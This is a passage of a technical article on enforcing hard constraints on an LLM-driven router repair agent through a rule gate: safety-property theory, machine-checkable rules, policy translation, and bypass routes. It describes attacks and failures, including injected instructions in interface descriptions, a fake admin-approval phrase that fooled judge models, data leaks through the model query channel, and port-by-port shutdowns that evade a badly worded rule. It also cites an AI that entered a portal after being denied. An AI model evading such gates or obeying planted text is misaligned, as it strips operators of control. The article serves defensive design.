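# Verifying that an autonomous network agent never violates its hard constraints

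## What a network repair agent does and what it must never do

A network repair agent is software that monitors a router or similar device, diagnoses faults and repairs them without a person approving each step. Network operators have long automated repairs with runbooks, which are scripts that engineers write in advance for known conditions. Newer agents instead send a description of the fault to a large language model, which suggests a fix, even for faults that no engineer foresaw. The suggestion can be wrong, and an agent that can configure a router can also cut off its operators' access to it. Designers therefore put a layer of fixed rules, called the gate, between the model and the device. The word "agent" covers the model, the gate, the sensors that feed them, the software that executes repairs and the records of all this. Some of the gate's rules are hard constraints, which are prohibitions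 that apply regardless of the fault, the model's suggestion or the operator's wishes.

The fullest public set of such rules comes from *Governance Framework for AI-Mediated Autonomous Network Device Management* (Smith and Pai, 2026), a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards. Smith and Pai work for Arrcus, a network vendor. Anyone may submit a draft, and this one has no IETF endorsement and is outside the IETF's publication streams. Drafts lapse after six months unless their authors renew them, and this one lists two expiry dates, 29 August and 25 September 2026, both now past. The IETF's page for the draft and the mirror at KAIST, a South Korean university, show only the first version, dated 25 March 2026.

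Other drafts are narrower in scope. *Problem Statement for Observability, Intervention and Control (I&C) in Multi-Agent Autonomous Networks* (Wu, Ceccarelli and colleagues, 2026) describes a problem without proposing a solution. The LLM4Net draft sent to the IETF (2026) keeps a human in the loop. It calls full automation impractical for now because models hallucinate and nobody is clearly accountable for their decisions.

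### The example router and its four constraints

A router forwards packets of data from one network towards another. Packets enter and leave through its interfaces, most of which are physical ports. Routers learn where to send packets by exchanging information with their neighbours. Routers in separately run networks use the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP) to exchange lists of the addresses they can reach, and each neighbour in such an exchange is called a peer. Routers inside one network use Open Shortest Path First (OSPF) to compute the path to each destination with the lowest total cost, where cost is a number assigned to each interface. The management plane is the interfaces and services that people and tools use to reach and configure the router.

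R1 is an imaginary router with 48 interfaces for traffic and 12 BGP peers. Engineers log in through a separate management interface, mgmt0. R1 also has a loopback, lo0, a virtual interface whose address does not depend on any single port. Loopbacks often serve as a second way to log in. The agent on R1 has an action registry, a fixed list of five actions it can take. Smith and Pai want every registered action to have a risk level, and by default an agent may run only low- and medium-risk actions on its own.

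| Action | Effect on R1 | Risk level | Default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear counters | Sets an interface's statistics back to zero | Low | Runs alone |
| Route refresh | Asks one BGP peer to send its routes again | Low | Runs alone |
| Session clear | Drops and restarts the session with one BGP peer | Medium | Runs alone |
| Interface toggle | Turns one interface off if it is on, or on if it is off | Medium | Runs alone |
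| OSPF cost change | Makes paths through one interface look cheaper or dearer | High | Waits for a person |

Four hard constraints apply to the agent:

- C1: it never impairs management access to R1.
- C2: it never shuts all of R1's interfaces at once.
- C3: it never sends credentials, configuration or topology (the map of what connects to what) to an unapproved destination.
- C4: it never acts without a working audit trail, the stored record of what it observed, proposed, decided and did.

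C1 restricts more than actions directed at protected targets. Smith and Pai protect management interfaces and loopbacks, so the agent may direct no action at them, and a check on the target's name is enough to enforce that rule. But changing the OSPF cost of an ordinary traffic interface, which is not a protected target, can move or break the path by which an engineer's login reaches lo0. Smith and Pai forbid any configuration change that could affect reachability of the management plane, yet they also list OSPF cost changes among the repairs an agent may make. They leave the implementer to reconcile the two. Human approval does not resolve the conflict, because hard constraints apply to approved actions as well as automatic ones.

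### One fault from detection to resolution

Suppose one of R1's peers, peer 7, normally sends about 9,000 routes, and one night the number falls to 3,000 while the session stays up. R1's telemetry collectors read the figure, and the anomaly detector flags it as abnormal compared with a baseline from earlier weeks. The agent then sends the AI model a structured query containing the device's state, the recent history, the permitted actions and a summary of the constraints. The model replies in a fixed format, proposing a route refresh directed at peer 7. Under Smith and Pai's rules, the model has no access to the device and can only propose actions. If the agent cannot parse the reply, it treats it as advice to call a human.

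The proposal now goes to the gate. Route refresh must be in the action registry and on the operator's allow list, the subset of actions approved for this deployment. It must not be on the block list, which overrides the allow list. The target must be a single named peer, so a proposal aimed at "all peers" fails, and it must not be a protected target. The gate also compares the action's risk level with the ceiling and counts recent repairs against the rate limits. If two or more critical anomalies arrive in the same collection cycle, such as the loss of several BGP peers together, the routers are probably recomputing their paths after some larger event, and a repair at that moment could make things worse. In that case the agent only monitors and raises the alarm. If the gate cannot complete a check, for example because the rate-limit data will not load, it refuses the action, which engineers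 call failing closed.

Once the gate has allowed the refresh, the agent must save the target's current state and must not proceed without that snapshot. The executor then sends the command through one of the standard configuration interfaces. Next, the agent collects fresh telemetry and runs the detector again. It has to bypass the timer that normally suppresses repeated alarms for 300 seconds, because otherwise a persistent fault would appear to be fixed. If the count is back near 9,000, the incident closes.

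If the count has not improved, the agent restores the saved state and escalates to an engineer, with a description of the fault, the repair it tried, the model's analysis and suggested next steps. An OSPF cost change needs to be restored this way, but a route refresh leaves nothing to restore. Smith and Pai also allow three retries per fault before escalation, but do not explain how that fits with escalating as soon as one repair fails to help.

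Suppose instead that the model misreads the telemetry and proposes toggling mgmt0. The name contains "mgmt", one of the patterns that mark a protected target, so the gate rejects the proposal and the agent logs the rejection. This is not a violation, because mgmt0 never went down and C1 held throughout. The agent may give the model the reason for the rejection and ask for another proposal. A violation would occur only if the toggle got past the gate and the engineers lost access.

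### What the draft requires beyond the single repair

Smith and Pai base their safety guarantees entirely on the rule layer, not the model. They want the agent to state the constraints in every prompt, but only to reduce useless proposals and help the model explain why it recommends calling a person. The gate must check each proposal as if the model had never seen the rules, partly because an attacker could steer the model by planting instructions in text stored on the device, such as an interface description, which can end up in the prompt. The gate applies the same checks to any resulting proposal. Developers also finalize the registry before deployment, and the agent must discard any suggested action outside it, so the list of actions the agent can take is short and known in advance, whatever the model suggests.

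Rate limits allow the agent five repairs an hour across the device by default, and an operator should not raise that above 20. The agent may make three repairs a day on any one target, or one if the action is irreversible. An irreversible action also requires a fault of critical severity. The agent counts repairs from the audit trail instead of from memory, so a restart does not reset the count. These limits slow an agent that is going wrong, but they don't forbid any particular action, so it could still make five bad repairs in an hour.

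The agent also has to track its own health, on a scale that Smith and Pai recommend:

| Level | What has failed | What the agent may still do |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | Everything, including repairs |
| 1 | The AI model is out of reach | Monitor, detect and alert |
| 2 | Notifications do not get through | Monitor, detect and log |
| 3 | The agent cannot write to its audit trail | Log locally |
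| 4 | Telemetry collection has stopped | Shut down safely |

Repairs are possible only at Level 0. A new installation starts with repairs switched off and dry-run mode switched on, and the operator has to change both settings before the agent can repair anything.

Operators can tune much of this. They cannot tune the ten absolute prohibitions, which Smith and Pai place beyond configuration, AI advice, the severity of a fault and operator override. The agent must never:

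1. delete any section of the device's configuration;
2. change routing policy, route maps or route filters;
3. change BGP autonomous system numbers, which identify whole networks to each other;
4. shut down every interface at the same time;
5. change the configuration of management access;
6. disable or alter authentication or authorisation;
7. alter its own rules or the logic of the gate;
8. run arbitrary commands on the device;
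9. send credentials, configuration or topology anywhere except to the AI service and alert channels that the operator has set up;
10. operate without a working audit trail.

C2, C3 and C4 correspond to items 4, 9 and 10. C1 combines item 5 with the broader rule on management access. The other six items matter just as much, but on R1 the registry already largely enforces them. None of its five actions deletes configuration, edits routing policy or runs free-form commands, so those prohibitions hold as long as the executor can run only the registry's actions. C1 to C4 are harder to enforce because the agent could break them during its ordinary work, which includes toggling interfaces and changing costs. It also has to send device state to the AI model to get a diagnosis, and Smith and Pai acknowledge that this creates a channel for data leaks.

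The paper ends with a checklist of the ten prohibitions for implementers to tick off. The first box is for confirming that the agent blocks deletion of configuration in all code paths, but the paper gives no method for deciding when anyone may tick it. The paper draws on experience with such systems in production networks but reports no test results.

### Repairing well, rarely doing harm, never breaking a constraint

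People who vouch for a repair agent may mean that it repairs well, that it rarely does harm, or that it never breaks a hard constraint. It is easy to mistake evidence of one for evidence of another.

If R1's agent fixes 95 out of 100 faults, it has a good repair record, but one of the five failures could still have taken down mgmt0. Whether an action harms traffic is also separate from whether it violates a constraint. Clearing a healthy BGP session disrupts traffic until the session recovers, but violates none of the four constraints. Sending R1's configuration to an unapproved server violates C3, even though every packet still arrives. An agent that refuses every proposal violates no constraints but also repairs nothing. Repair quality and harm are matters of degree, so an operator can estimate them as rates and weigh them against cost. The claim that an agent never violates its hard constraints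 covers every situation it could meet, so a single counterexample disproves it, and repair statistics contribute very little to verifying it.

Most published research concerns the reading and diagnosing parts of the job. Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps*, surveyed work up to 28 August 2026 on language models in network and IT operations, and asked whether assurance grows with the authority that operators give an agent. Of the 185 sources in their evidence base, 28 evaluate a language-model component directly on an operational task, and only 13 of those 28 describe working operational systems. Eight of the 13 systems only read and analyse. The other five can propose or carry out limited changes, and four of them have done so, mostly in testbeds and sandboxes. None of the 13 studies tested the whole chain from proposal through independent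 verification and execution to rollback. Thirteen systems is a small sample, and Bilal and colleagues note that some companies describe their agents only in engineering reports or product documents, or not at all. Unpublished evidence may therefore be better, but outsiders cannot tell.

### How far operators have gone by late 2026

The industry measures autonomy on a scale from TM Forum, a telecoms association, that runs from 0 (manual) to 5 (fully autonomous). At Level 4 the network handles most situations itself. *Network Automation and Autonomy Phase III* (2026), from the mobile operators' group NGMN Alliance, places most mobile operators at Level 2 or 3. Fierce Network's article *Telcos pick up the pace to Level 4 autonomous networks* reports a TM Forum survey of 125 people at 80 companies, in which 21% put their own company at Level 3 or above overall, up from 19% a year earlier. The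 article also cites an Accenture study that found 79% of operators still at Level 0 or 1. These estimates may differ partly because of how autonomy is measured. TM Forum has found its own rating tool too subjective and is revising it. Operators that declare Level 4 do so for particular parts of their networks. *Agentic AI in telecoms* (Okeleke, 2026), an analyst's tracker of more than 46 projects, concludes that most operators are still running pilots.

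Some agents are nonetheless at work in live networks. Deutsche Telekom's RAN Guardian monitors the company's German radio network. According to TelecomTV's *DT, Google Cloud expand agentic AI collaboration with MINDR* (2026), it had identified 237,000 events so far that year, and the company says it cut the time needed to manage a major event from hours to about a minute. Deutsche Telekom is extending the approach to its transport and core networks under the name MINDR. China Mobile credits Level 4 operations centres with a 30% cut in average repair time, according to Fierce Network. These figures do not show whether either company's agents have ever broken a prohibition.

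The same operators still make the final decision where a mistake would be expensive. Deutsche Telekom requires human approval for critical changes (Tomás, 2026, *Deutsche Telekom expands agentic AI from RAN to network-wide automation*). Verizon is moving towards agents that act across its network while it keeps control of their goals, outcomes and guardrails (Blackman, 2026, *Where the agentic world kicks in*). The NGMN Alliance recommends starting even Level 4 systems under supervision and giving them more freedom as trust in them grows.

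Their caution also has reasons outside telecoms. Pearce (2026), in *Autonomous networks are one thing*, points to a recent case in which an AI system got into an Australian government portal after the portal denied its first request. Pearce asks how much freedom an operator can safely give an agent if it cannot prove what the agent did, why, and whether it stayed within its limits. TM Forum is working on ways to provide this proof, but the NGMN Alliance lists the certification of autonomous networks among the industry's open questions. The alliance's standard for Level 4 is that operators trust the AI as much as a skilled human. Skilled engineers occasionally lock themselves out of a router, so that standard is too low for C1 to C4.

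## Writing each prohibition as a rule a machine can check

C1 to C4 are English sentences, and two engineers could disagree about whether R1's agent had broken one. A gate needs a rule that uses only data the gate has and always gives the same answer for the same data. The wording of the rule matters as much as its enforcement, because a gate can apply a badly written rule correctly and still let the engineers lose access to their router.

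### Violations that nothing later can repair

Hard constraints should be what computer scientists call safety properties, which are rules that some bad thing never happens. More precisely, a rule is a safety property if every run of the system that breaks it contains a step after which no continuation could comply. A finite history is therefore enough to show any violation. If R1's agent shuts mgmt0, it has violated C1 even if it turns the interface back on 30 seconds later. "The agent eventually repairs every fault" is not a safety property, because the repair could still come however long a fault has lasted.

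In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), Schneider studied mechanisms that monitor a system step by step and halt it before a forbidden step. He proved that they can enforce only safety properties, because they have no information about future steps. Some safety properties cannot be enforced either. In *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (2012), Basin, Jugé and colleagues distinguished the events a monitor can block from those it can only observe, such as a failure or a clock tick. A monitor can enforce "no logins for three time units after a failure" because it can block the login. It cannot enforce the safety property "every request gets a delivery within three time units", because it cannot block the clock ticks.

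On R1, the gate can observe a cut cable but cannot prevent one. If C2 required at least one interface to be up at all times, a cut cable could violate it regardless of what the gate did. C1 to C4 must therefore restrict the agent's actions, not the router's state.

### What each check has to look at

Prohibitions differ in how much a gate must know to apply them. Some forbid an action whatever the circumstances. Others forbid a state that an action would produce, depend on what has already happened, or restrict where information goes. The ten prohibitions that Smith and Pai list, and R1's four constraints, sort like this:

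| Kind of rule | Prohibitions in the draft | On R1 | Data the check needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| By action | Deleting configuration; changing routing policy, autonomous system numbers, management access settings, authentication or the agent's own rules; running arbitrary commands | C1, for actions directed at a protected target | The proposal, the action registry, the list of protected targets |
| By resulting state | Shutting every interface | C2, and C1 for side effects on management traffic | The current state of every interface; for C1, also the path of management traffic |
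| By history | Operating without an audit trail | C4 | The audit trail, and confirmation that the latest write succeeded |
| By information flow | Sending credentials, configuration or topology to outsiders | C3 | The destination, the content and where the content came from |

Any of this data can be missing when the gate makes a decision. The gate should then fail closed, but the language of the rules can prevent this. In *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026) write rules for agents in Datalog, a database query language in which any fact that nobody has supplied counts as false. For example, a rule might be "refuse the toggle if the target is protected". If the protected list fails to load, no target counts as protected, so the rule refuses nothing and raises no error.

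The safer rule is "allow the toggle only if the inventory confirms that the target is an ordinary traffic port", with refusal as the default. A missing inventory then stops every toggle. Palumbo and colleagues leave the default to whoever deploys the system, so an operator has to set it deliberately.

Old data can do as much damage as missing data. Suppose the agent sends a toggle command to turn a dead port back on, but the port recovers by itself just before the command arrives. The toggle then shuts the port down. Every reading that a rule relies on therefore needs a timestamp and a maximum age.

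### What a gate can enforce exactly

Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, worked out which rules a gate can enforce on an agent whose actions are irreversible. Ray requires the gate to be sound, meaning that the executed actions never break the rule, whatever the agent proposes. The gate must also be transparent, meaning that it never interferes with a sequence of proposals that would have complied anyway, which rules out a gate that achieves soundness by refusing everything.

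Ray proves that a gate can be both only if the rule is a safety property and the gate can compute, from past actions and the facts supplied to it, whether the next action would complete a violation. The gate then keeps track of the history and refuses exactly the actions that would complete one. If the rule is not a safety property, there is some forbidden run whose every beginning is also the beginning of a permitted run. A transparent gate has to allow each step of that run, so it allows the whole run.

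Ray's example is "every payment is eventually followed by a confirmation". The gate must allow the payment, since a confirmation may follow, and if none comes it is too late to block the payment. C4 would be unenforceable for the same reason if it read "every action is later logged". An enforceable version is "no action starts until its record is in the audit trail". The agent can only log the outcome afterwards, but the gate can refuse the next action until that outcome is on record, so at most one action at a time lacks a complete record.

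The theorem assumes that the facts supplied to the gate are correct. Ray imagines an assistant that sends email and makes payments. A gate can enforce a daily cap on transfers to each recipient exactly, because the check needs only arithmetic on past payments. Enforcing "Never email personal data to an unapproved recipient" requires recognising personal data, and the only tool available for that is a classifier that is sometimes wrong. Lowering the share of violations the gate misses generally raises the share of harmless actions it blocks, and vice versa. The information available to the classifier limits how good this trade-off can be, and no combination of classifiers reading the same information can beat that limit.

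The trade-off can be severe. Ray had 23 AI judges score 132 short instructions from AgentDojo, a benchmark of attacks on tool-using agents. When Ray set the judges' thresholds to miss at most 5% of violations, every judge blocked everything. With a 10% target, one of the better judges, Gemma-2-9B, missed 1% of violations and blocked 78% of the harmless instructions. The instructions came without context, and judges that see context might do better. Judges are also easy to mislead. Adding one phrase that claimed an administrator's prior approval raised the miss rate of 8 out of 11 judges by 20 to 60 percentage points. On R1, an attacker could put such a phrase in an interface description.

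A version of C3 that read "never send anything containing sensitive data" would therefore have an error rate and no guarantee. A deeper problem with information flow, which Schneider describes, is that a single run does not show whether information leaked. Suppose the agent sends "OK" to an unknown server every minute. Whoever runs the server learns something about a password if the agent sends "OK" only while that password is in use, but learns nothing if the agent would send it regardless of R1's configuration. The messages look identical in both cases. Monitors therefore enforce a stricter rule that implies the intended one. For C3, the obvious substitute is to ban connections to any destination not on an approved list, whatever the content.

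That check has to cover every outgoing connection, not only the proposals the gate examines. None of R1's five registered actions sends data anywhere. The data leaves in queries to the AI model and in alerts. The guarantee from Palumbo and colleagues likewise holds only if the monitor intercepts every relevant action before it takes effect and receives accurate facts.

An agent can send too much data even to an approved destination. Smith and Pai permit the agent to send configuration to the AI service, but advise keeping full device credentials and topology databases out of prompts. Palumbo and colleagues' monitor can enforce such advice without judging content. It records which events each message may depend on, so anything the agent produces after reading a secret is labelled "secret", and a rule can block it from being sent. In a small test, an agent with only a written warning leaked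 top-secret data in all five attacks, and with the rules it leaked none. On AgentDojo, adding the rules to a prompt-based defence cut successful attacks from 14.1% to 0.9%, but also cut completion of ordinary tasks from 83.7% to 62.5%.

Ray's last result shows that logs from an agent that ran without a gate may not show how it will behave with one. Ray constructs two systems whose ungated logs are statistically identical, but after a refusal, one stops safely and the other may propose a new violation. No analysis of the logs can tell them apart, because the logs contain no refusals. R1's agent may react in either way, since it can tell the model why the gate rejected a proposal and ask for another.

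Ray also saw the effect when running 389 tasks with and without a gate. With a lenient gate, 29 attacks succeeded only when the gate was off, and 22 succeeded only when it was on. With a strict gate, the figures were 34 and 5, but in a larger set of runs the strict gate blocked 78% of all tool calls. The agent's reaction does not threaten safety for a rule that the gate enforces exactly, because soundness covers every possible sequence of proposals. The reaction does matter for content filters and for estimates of how many faults the agent will still repair.

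### Where the wording goes wrong on R1

A rule that a machine can enforce exactly may still forbid the wrong thing. Smith and Pai identify loopbacks partly by name, counting any interface whose name begins with "lo". If one of R1's traffic ports is named "local-uplink", the gate will refuse every repair directed at it. Smith and Pai treat any match as final, so the operator cannot exempt the port and has to rename it. The false match blocks some repairs but endangers nobody.

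The opposite mistake, allowing a forbidden action, is dangerous. Suppose engineers reach lo0 through eth12, an ordinary traffic port. Its name matches no pattern, so the rule would let the agent shut the port and lock them out. The operator can add eth12 to the protected list, but the list will be wrong as soon as management traffic moves to another port. C1 is meant to protect the path, so the rule should refuse any action that would change or break the path from the engineers' network to mgmt0 or lo0, even briefly. A network model, which is software that computes paths from configuration files, can check for this. This rule is stricter than C1 because it refuses a change even when the new path would work, but it avoids having to decide how long an interruption must last to count as impairment.

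C2 has a different weakness. Smith and Pai prohibit "shutting down all interfaces simultaneously", which their checklist shortens to a block on bulk shutdown. R1's agent has no bulk action, so it passes that check automatically, but it can still shut down 48 ports one at a time. This takes less than ten hours at the default limit of five actions an hour, and less than two and a half at the maximum of 20. The daily limit of three actions per target does not prevent this, because each port needs only one action.

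Several softer rules might interrupt the sequence, but none is certain to:

- The agent must undo a repair that does not help. But if the fault was a high error count on a port, shutting the port ends the errors. Unless the detector also treats the closed port as a fault, the agent counts the repair as a success.
- The agent must hold off when critical alarms arrive together, but shutdowns 12 minutes apart may never produce two at once.
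- The agent must call an engineer if it uses up its hourly limit while faults remain. If each shutdown appears to cure its fault, no faults remain.
- The agent should announce every repair. An engineer who reads the announcements would probably step in, but the gate cannot count on that.

Changing the rule to forbid the state in which all of R1's interfaces are down, however the agent gets there, would also achieve nothing. R1's interfaces include mgmt0 and lo0, which the agent is never allowed to shut, so its actions alone can never bring about that state. The agent could shut all 48 traffic ports and stop R1 from forwarding anything, and C2 would still hold and pass every test.

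Logicians call such a rule vacuous, and software can look for vacuous rules. The tool in *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (Mondl, Maisel and Brock, 2026) checks for them. To catch this one, a checker would have to read C1 and C2 together and know which interfaces R1 has. But Ray proves that once a rule language has two counters that can go up and down and be tested for zero, no program can decide in every case whether a rule will ever apply. A program can decide this for a restricted language whose counters only go up, which is enough for caps and quotas, and that is a good reason to write hard constraints in a simple language.

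A working version of C2 counts traffic ports only. Let U be the set of traffic ports that are up, and let F be a minimum that the operator chooses. The gate allows the agent to shut port p only if

|U \ {p}| ≥ F

That is, at least F ports must remain up after removing p. Any F of 1 or more satisfies C2, and F = 40 would be a sensible choice for R1. A port must count as up only if its link works, since a port with a cut cable can still be switched on. The gate must finish one action before it considers the next, because two simultaneous proposals could each rely on the port that the other is about to shut. If outside faults leave only 38 ports up, the agent may not shut any more but may still turn ports on.

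### When undoing a change is forbidden

Smith and Pai require the agent to undo any change that doesn't help, which can conflict with their prohibitions. Suppose R1 derives a port's OSPF cost from the port's speed, and the agent adds a configuration line that sets the cost explicitly. Undoing this change means deleting the line. The prohibition covers deleting a configuration "section or container", and a single line is arguably neither, but the checklist requires the agent to block deletion of configuration in all code paths. An agent that follows the checklist therefore cannot fully undo its own change. It could set the cost to its old value, which would restore the traffic, but the cost would no longer adjust if the port's speed changed.

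The second conflict arises if the audit trail fails after the agent has made a change but not yet undone it. The agent must roll back, but it must not operate without an audit trail. Smith and Pai define a remediation action as any modification that the agent makes in response to an anomaly, which appears to include the undo. The rule about critical alarms creates the same conflict, because a bad change can set off several alarms at once, and the rule then bars the agent from doing anything, even reversing the change.

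Bilal and colleagues identify priority conflicts like these as one of the most common sources of ambiguity in operators' instructions. The configuration must specify precedence even when the instructions do not, so someone has to choose in advance. C4 holds in all circumstances, so the prohibition takes precedence, and the bad change stays in place until an engineer arrives.

It is better to avoid the conflict by design. NETCONF, a standard configuration interface, has an optional feature called confirmed commit. The agent records the change and the planned undo, then applies the change provisionally. The router restores the old configuration unless the agent confirms in time, so if the audit trail fails, the agent does nothing and the router reverts. This also solves the deletion problem, because the router removes the line instead of the agent. The feature only works on routers that support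 it, and the agent has to finish its check before the timer runs out.

### Turning written policy into code

Engineers can code ten prohibitions by hand, but operators also have long policy documents, which language models can now translate into rules. Early results were poor. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of studies published from 2022 to May 2026, cites a benchmark in which only 24.8% to 34.2% of translations into a formal planning language had the right meaning.

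Newer methods give the model less to do. Habib, Zhang and Haider (2026), in *Extracting Next Generation Access Control Policies from Natural Language Using LLMs*, have it fill in a fixed form that states who may, must or must not do what, to which resource and under which condition. An ordinary compiler then turns the form into rules. They tested this on 714 sentences from requirements documents for health records, course registration and conference management, and judged 95.7% of the results faithful to the original sentence. This is a large improvement but not enough for hard constraints. If the same error rate applied to ten prohibitions and errors were independent, the chance of at least one wrong rule would be about one in three.

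The errors are also hard to see. Four of the 31 faulty results had dropped a condition. If a translation of C3 lost the words "to an unapproved destination", the agent could no longer send R1's state to the AI model and could diagnose nothing. If a permission to shut ports lost the condition that 40 must remain, the agent could shut them all. Conditions can also be lost because of limits in the target language. The enforcement engine Habib and colleagues used cannot check conditions, so their first version granted 98 of 715 permissions too broadly. Their stricter version withholds those permissions and leaves another program to check the conditions. Cedar, the language Mondl and colleagues use, does not store past events, so C4 and the rate limits would need a separate component to track history.

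Other failures occur because the model can choose its own words. *PolicyKG* (2026) reports that models asked to write rules directly invent names that match nothing in the real system, and confuse obligations, permissions and prohibitions. According to *Prose2Policy (P2P)* (2026), repeated runs on the same sentence can produce different but valid code. An operator should therefore translate each prohibition once, review the result and freeze it.

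Structural checks alone catch few errors. In an earlier experiment that Habib and colleagues cite, they found 11 of 120 deliberately inserted errors in which a rule named too broad a resource. Another method found 109 of these errors by translating each rule back into English and asking a language model, in a separate query, whether the original sentence states it. On the 714 real sentences, this back-translation and a few simple rule checks sent 10.5% to a human reviewer and caught 26 of the 31 errors. In three of the five missed errors, the rule had lost a condition, so reviewers should compare conditions word by word.

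A translation can also be too strict, and tests that count only refusals will not reveal this. Mondl and colleagues translated a hospital policy of 88 rules, 23 of which an earlier team had coded by hand. They replayed recorded runs of an agent doing ordinary hospital tasks without those hand-coded rules, and the translated rules blocked all 89 runs that tried to change a record. The test measured how much of the policy the rules covered, not whether the agent could still work. The agent also had no chance to respond to a refusal, because the runs were recordings. Ray describes this gap in evidence.

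For R1, a review could combine the best of these methods. The reviewers first split each sentence into rules with one condition each, as *From Natural Language Policies to Executable Obligations* (2026) does for in-car assistants. They then check that every requirement has at least one rule and that every rule has a requirement that justifies it, as Palumbo and colleagues recommend. Next, they translate the rules back into natural language and search for contradictory or vacuous rules. Finally, for each rule, an engineer writes at least one proposal that the rule must refuse and one that it must allow. If the allowed cases had included a repair to local-uplink, the test would have exposed the faulty name pattern. Until the rules pass, the operator should treat them as untrusted input, as *NetInspector* (2026) treats machine-translated network policy.

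### The finished rules for R1

These rules apply to every action, including those a person has approved. The 40-port minimum and the ten-second age limit are choices for R1 that another operator could set differently.

| Constraint | Rule | Data needed | If data is missing or old | What the rule cannot prevent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C1: management access | Allow an action only if its target is confirmed as unprotected and the path from the engineers' network to mgmt0 and lo0 stays the same during and after it | Inventory and protected list; current configuration and routes; result from the network model | Refuse | Outages that the agent did not cause; harm that the network model fails to predict |
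| C2: interfaces | Allow the agent to shut a traffic port only if at least 40 others stay up; decide and complete one action at a time | Link state of all 48 traffic ports, at most ten seconds old | Count an unreadable port as down; refuse to toggle it | Ports that fail by themselves |
| C3: data leaving R1 | Allow outgoing connections only to the approved AI service and alert channels; refuse any message that may derive from stored device credentials | Approved list; destination of each connection; record of what each message depends on | Refuse to send | Misuse of data by an approved recipient; sensitive configuration in a permitted message |
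| C4: audit trail | Start an action only after its record and planned undo are in the audit trail, and only if every earlier action has a recorded outcome | Confirmation of each write; list of actions without an outcome | Refuse; leave any unconfirmed change for the router to revert | Failure of the audit trail while an action is under way |

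## Checking the gate that blocks forbidden actions

The finished rules protect R1 only if the gate examines every change before it reaches the router and applies the rules correctly. Engineers should first check that the agent cannot bypass the gate, and then check that the gate applies the rules correctly, because even a flawless gate cannot block a change that reaches R1 another way.

### Closing the other routes to the router

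In computer security, a reference monitor is a component that stands between programs and the things they try to change. The idea comes from a 1972 study for the US Air Force, which set three requirements. The monitor must check every access, which is called complete mediation. The programs it controls must not be able to tamper with it. It must also be small enough for people to analyse and test thoroughly.

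Smith and Pai apply the first requirement to the AI model: all its proposals must go through the gate, with no bypass path. But some changes to R1 do not begin as proposals. When a repair fails, for example, the agent restores the saved state, and the restore is itself a configuration change. An engineer checking R1 should look for at least these routes:

| Route | How a change could miss the gate | What closes the route |
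|---|---|---|
| Stored credentials | An engineer's login key is still on the agent's server, where the agent's software can read it | Give the agent one account, and let only the executor read its key |
| Open sessions | A session that began before the operator tightened permissions may keep its old rights | End the agent's sessions whenever permissions change |
| Other protocols | R1 accepts changes typed at its command line as well as through NETCONF | Block the agent's server from every service it does not need |
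| Scripts on the router | R1 shuts a port when a certain message appears in its log, and the agent can cause that message | Remove the script, or treat its trigger as an action that needs the gate's permission |
| Rollback | The executor restores a snapshot without asking the gate | Submit each restore to the gate, and limit it to the settings that the repair changed |
| Delayed approval | A person approves a cost change, and a ticketing system runs it an hour later | Run the gate again immediately before execution |

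With confirmed commit, the router reverts a change by itself unless the change is confirmed before a timer expires. The gate cannot intercept this revert, so it has to check both the new configuration and the return to the old one before the change starts. The agent should also lock the configuration while the timer runs. Otherwise the revert can erase a change that an engineer made in the meantime.

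To show that the list is complete, engineers should read the accounts, keys, sessions and services from R1 itself, since documentation may be out of date. They can then try a harmless write through each route, such as editing the text description of an unused port. Every attempt that bypasses the gate should fail. Afterwards, they can compare R1's own log of changes with the gate's decisions. If a change under the agent's account has no matching decision, they missed a route.

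People can also open a route around the gate. Microsoft's Azure Front Door service receives internet traffic for customers' websites and applications. Tiwari, Srivastava and Chawla (2025) describe in *Azure Front Door* how a software defect produced faulty configuration data on 7 October 2025. The service's protection system stopped the data from spreading. Two days later, engineers cleaning up the stuck data by hand bypassed that system, and the data crashed servers, mainly in Europe and Africa. Microsoft now sends cleanup work through the same checks as any other change.

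The second requirement, protection from tampering, means the agent's account must not be able to write to the gate's program, rules or protected list. Smith and Pai suggest that the agent log a warning at startup if its governance document has changed since the last integrity check. A warning alone leaves the altered rules in force, so for C1 to C4 the agent should refuse to start.

The gate's size is harder to control. Most of R1's gate is a few comparisons and lookups, but the path rule for C1 relies on a network model, which is a much larger program. Checking the gate can show that it blocks an action whenever the model predicts a changed path or returns no result. Showing that the model predicts paths correctly requires separate evidence.

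### Trying every proposal

R1's action registry is short enough that engineers can disconnect the executor, submit every possible proposal to the gate, and inspect each result. R1 has 50 interfaces, counting mgmt0 and lo0. An OSPF cost is a 16-bit number, so it has 65,536 possible values.

| Action | Targets | Values for each target | Proposals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear counters | 50 interfaces | 1 | 50 |
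| Interface toggle | 50 interfaces | 1 | 50 |
| Route refresh | 12 peers | 1 | 12 |
| Session clear | 12 peers | 1 | 12 |
| OSPF cost change | 50 interfaces | 65,536 | 3,276,800 |
| Total | | | 3,276,924 |

At one millisecond per decision, this takes about 55 minutes. The gate must refuse 131,124 of the proposals whatever state the network is in, and permitting any of them is a bug. These are all the actions directed at mgmt0 or lo0, plus every attempt to set a traffic port's cost to zero, which is below the range of 1 to 65,534 that Smith and Pai allow.

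Cost changes normally wait for a person's approval, so the test has to mark each one as approved. Otherwise the gate could hold them all without applying the rules the test is meant to check.

The list is complete only if the gate accepts nothing outside it. Some routers treat "eth12" and "Ethernet12" as the same port, and a gate that compares text could protect the port under one spelling but not the other. The gate should therefore accept only the 62 exact names of R1's interfaces and peers. To test the code that reads proposals, engineers can feed it large amounts of random and malformed text, a technique called fuzzing.

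Even so, the test covers only the state R1 was in at the time. With all 48 traffic ports up, a gate that required only 30 ports to stay up instead of 40 would pass all 3,276,924 cases, because shutting any one port leaves 47 up.

### States and histories that nobody can list

Each of the 48 traffic ports can be up or down, which gives 2⁴⁸, or about 281 trillion, combinations. Testing a single toggle in all of them would take about 8,900 years at one millisecond per test. The gate's output also depends on earlier repairs and on the time, and there are about 65 quadrillion sequences of ten toggles.

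An SMT solver avoids the list by reasoning about whole groups of states together. (The letters stand for satisfiability modulo theories.) It takes a logical formula and looks for values that make it true, or proves that there are none. To check C2, an engineer translates the gate's code into a formula and asks the solver for a counterexample, meaning a port p and a set U of working ports for which

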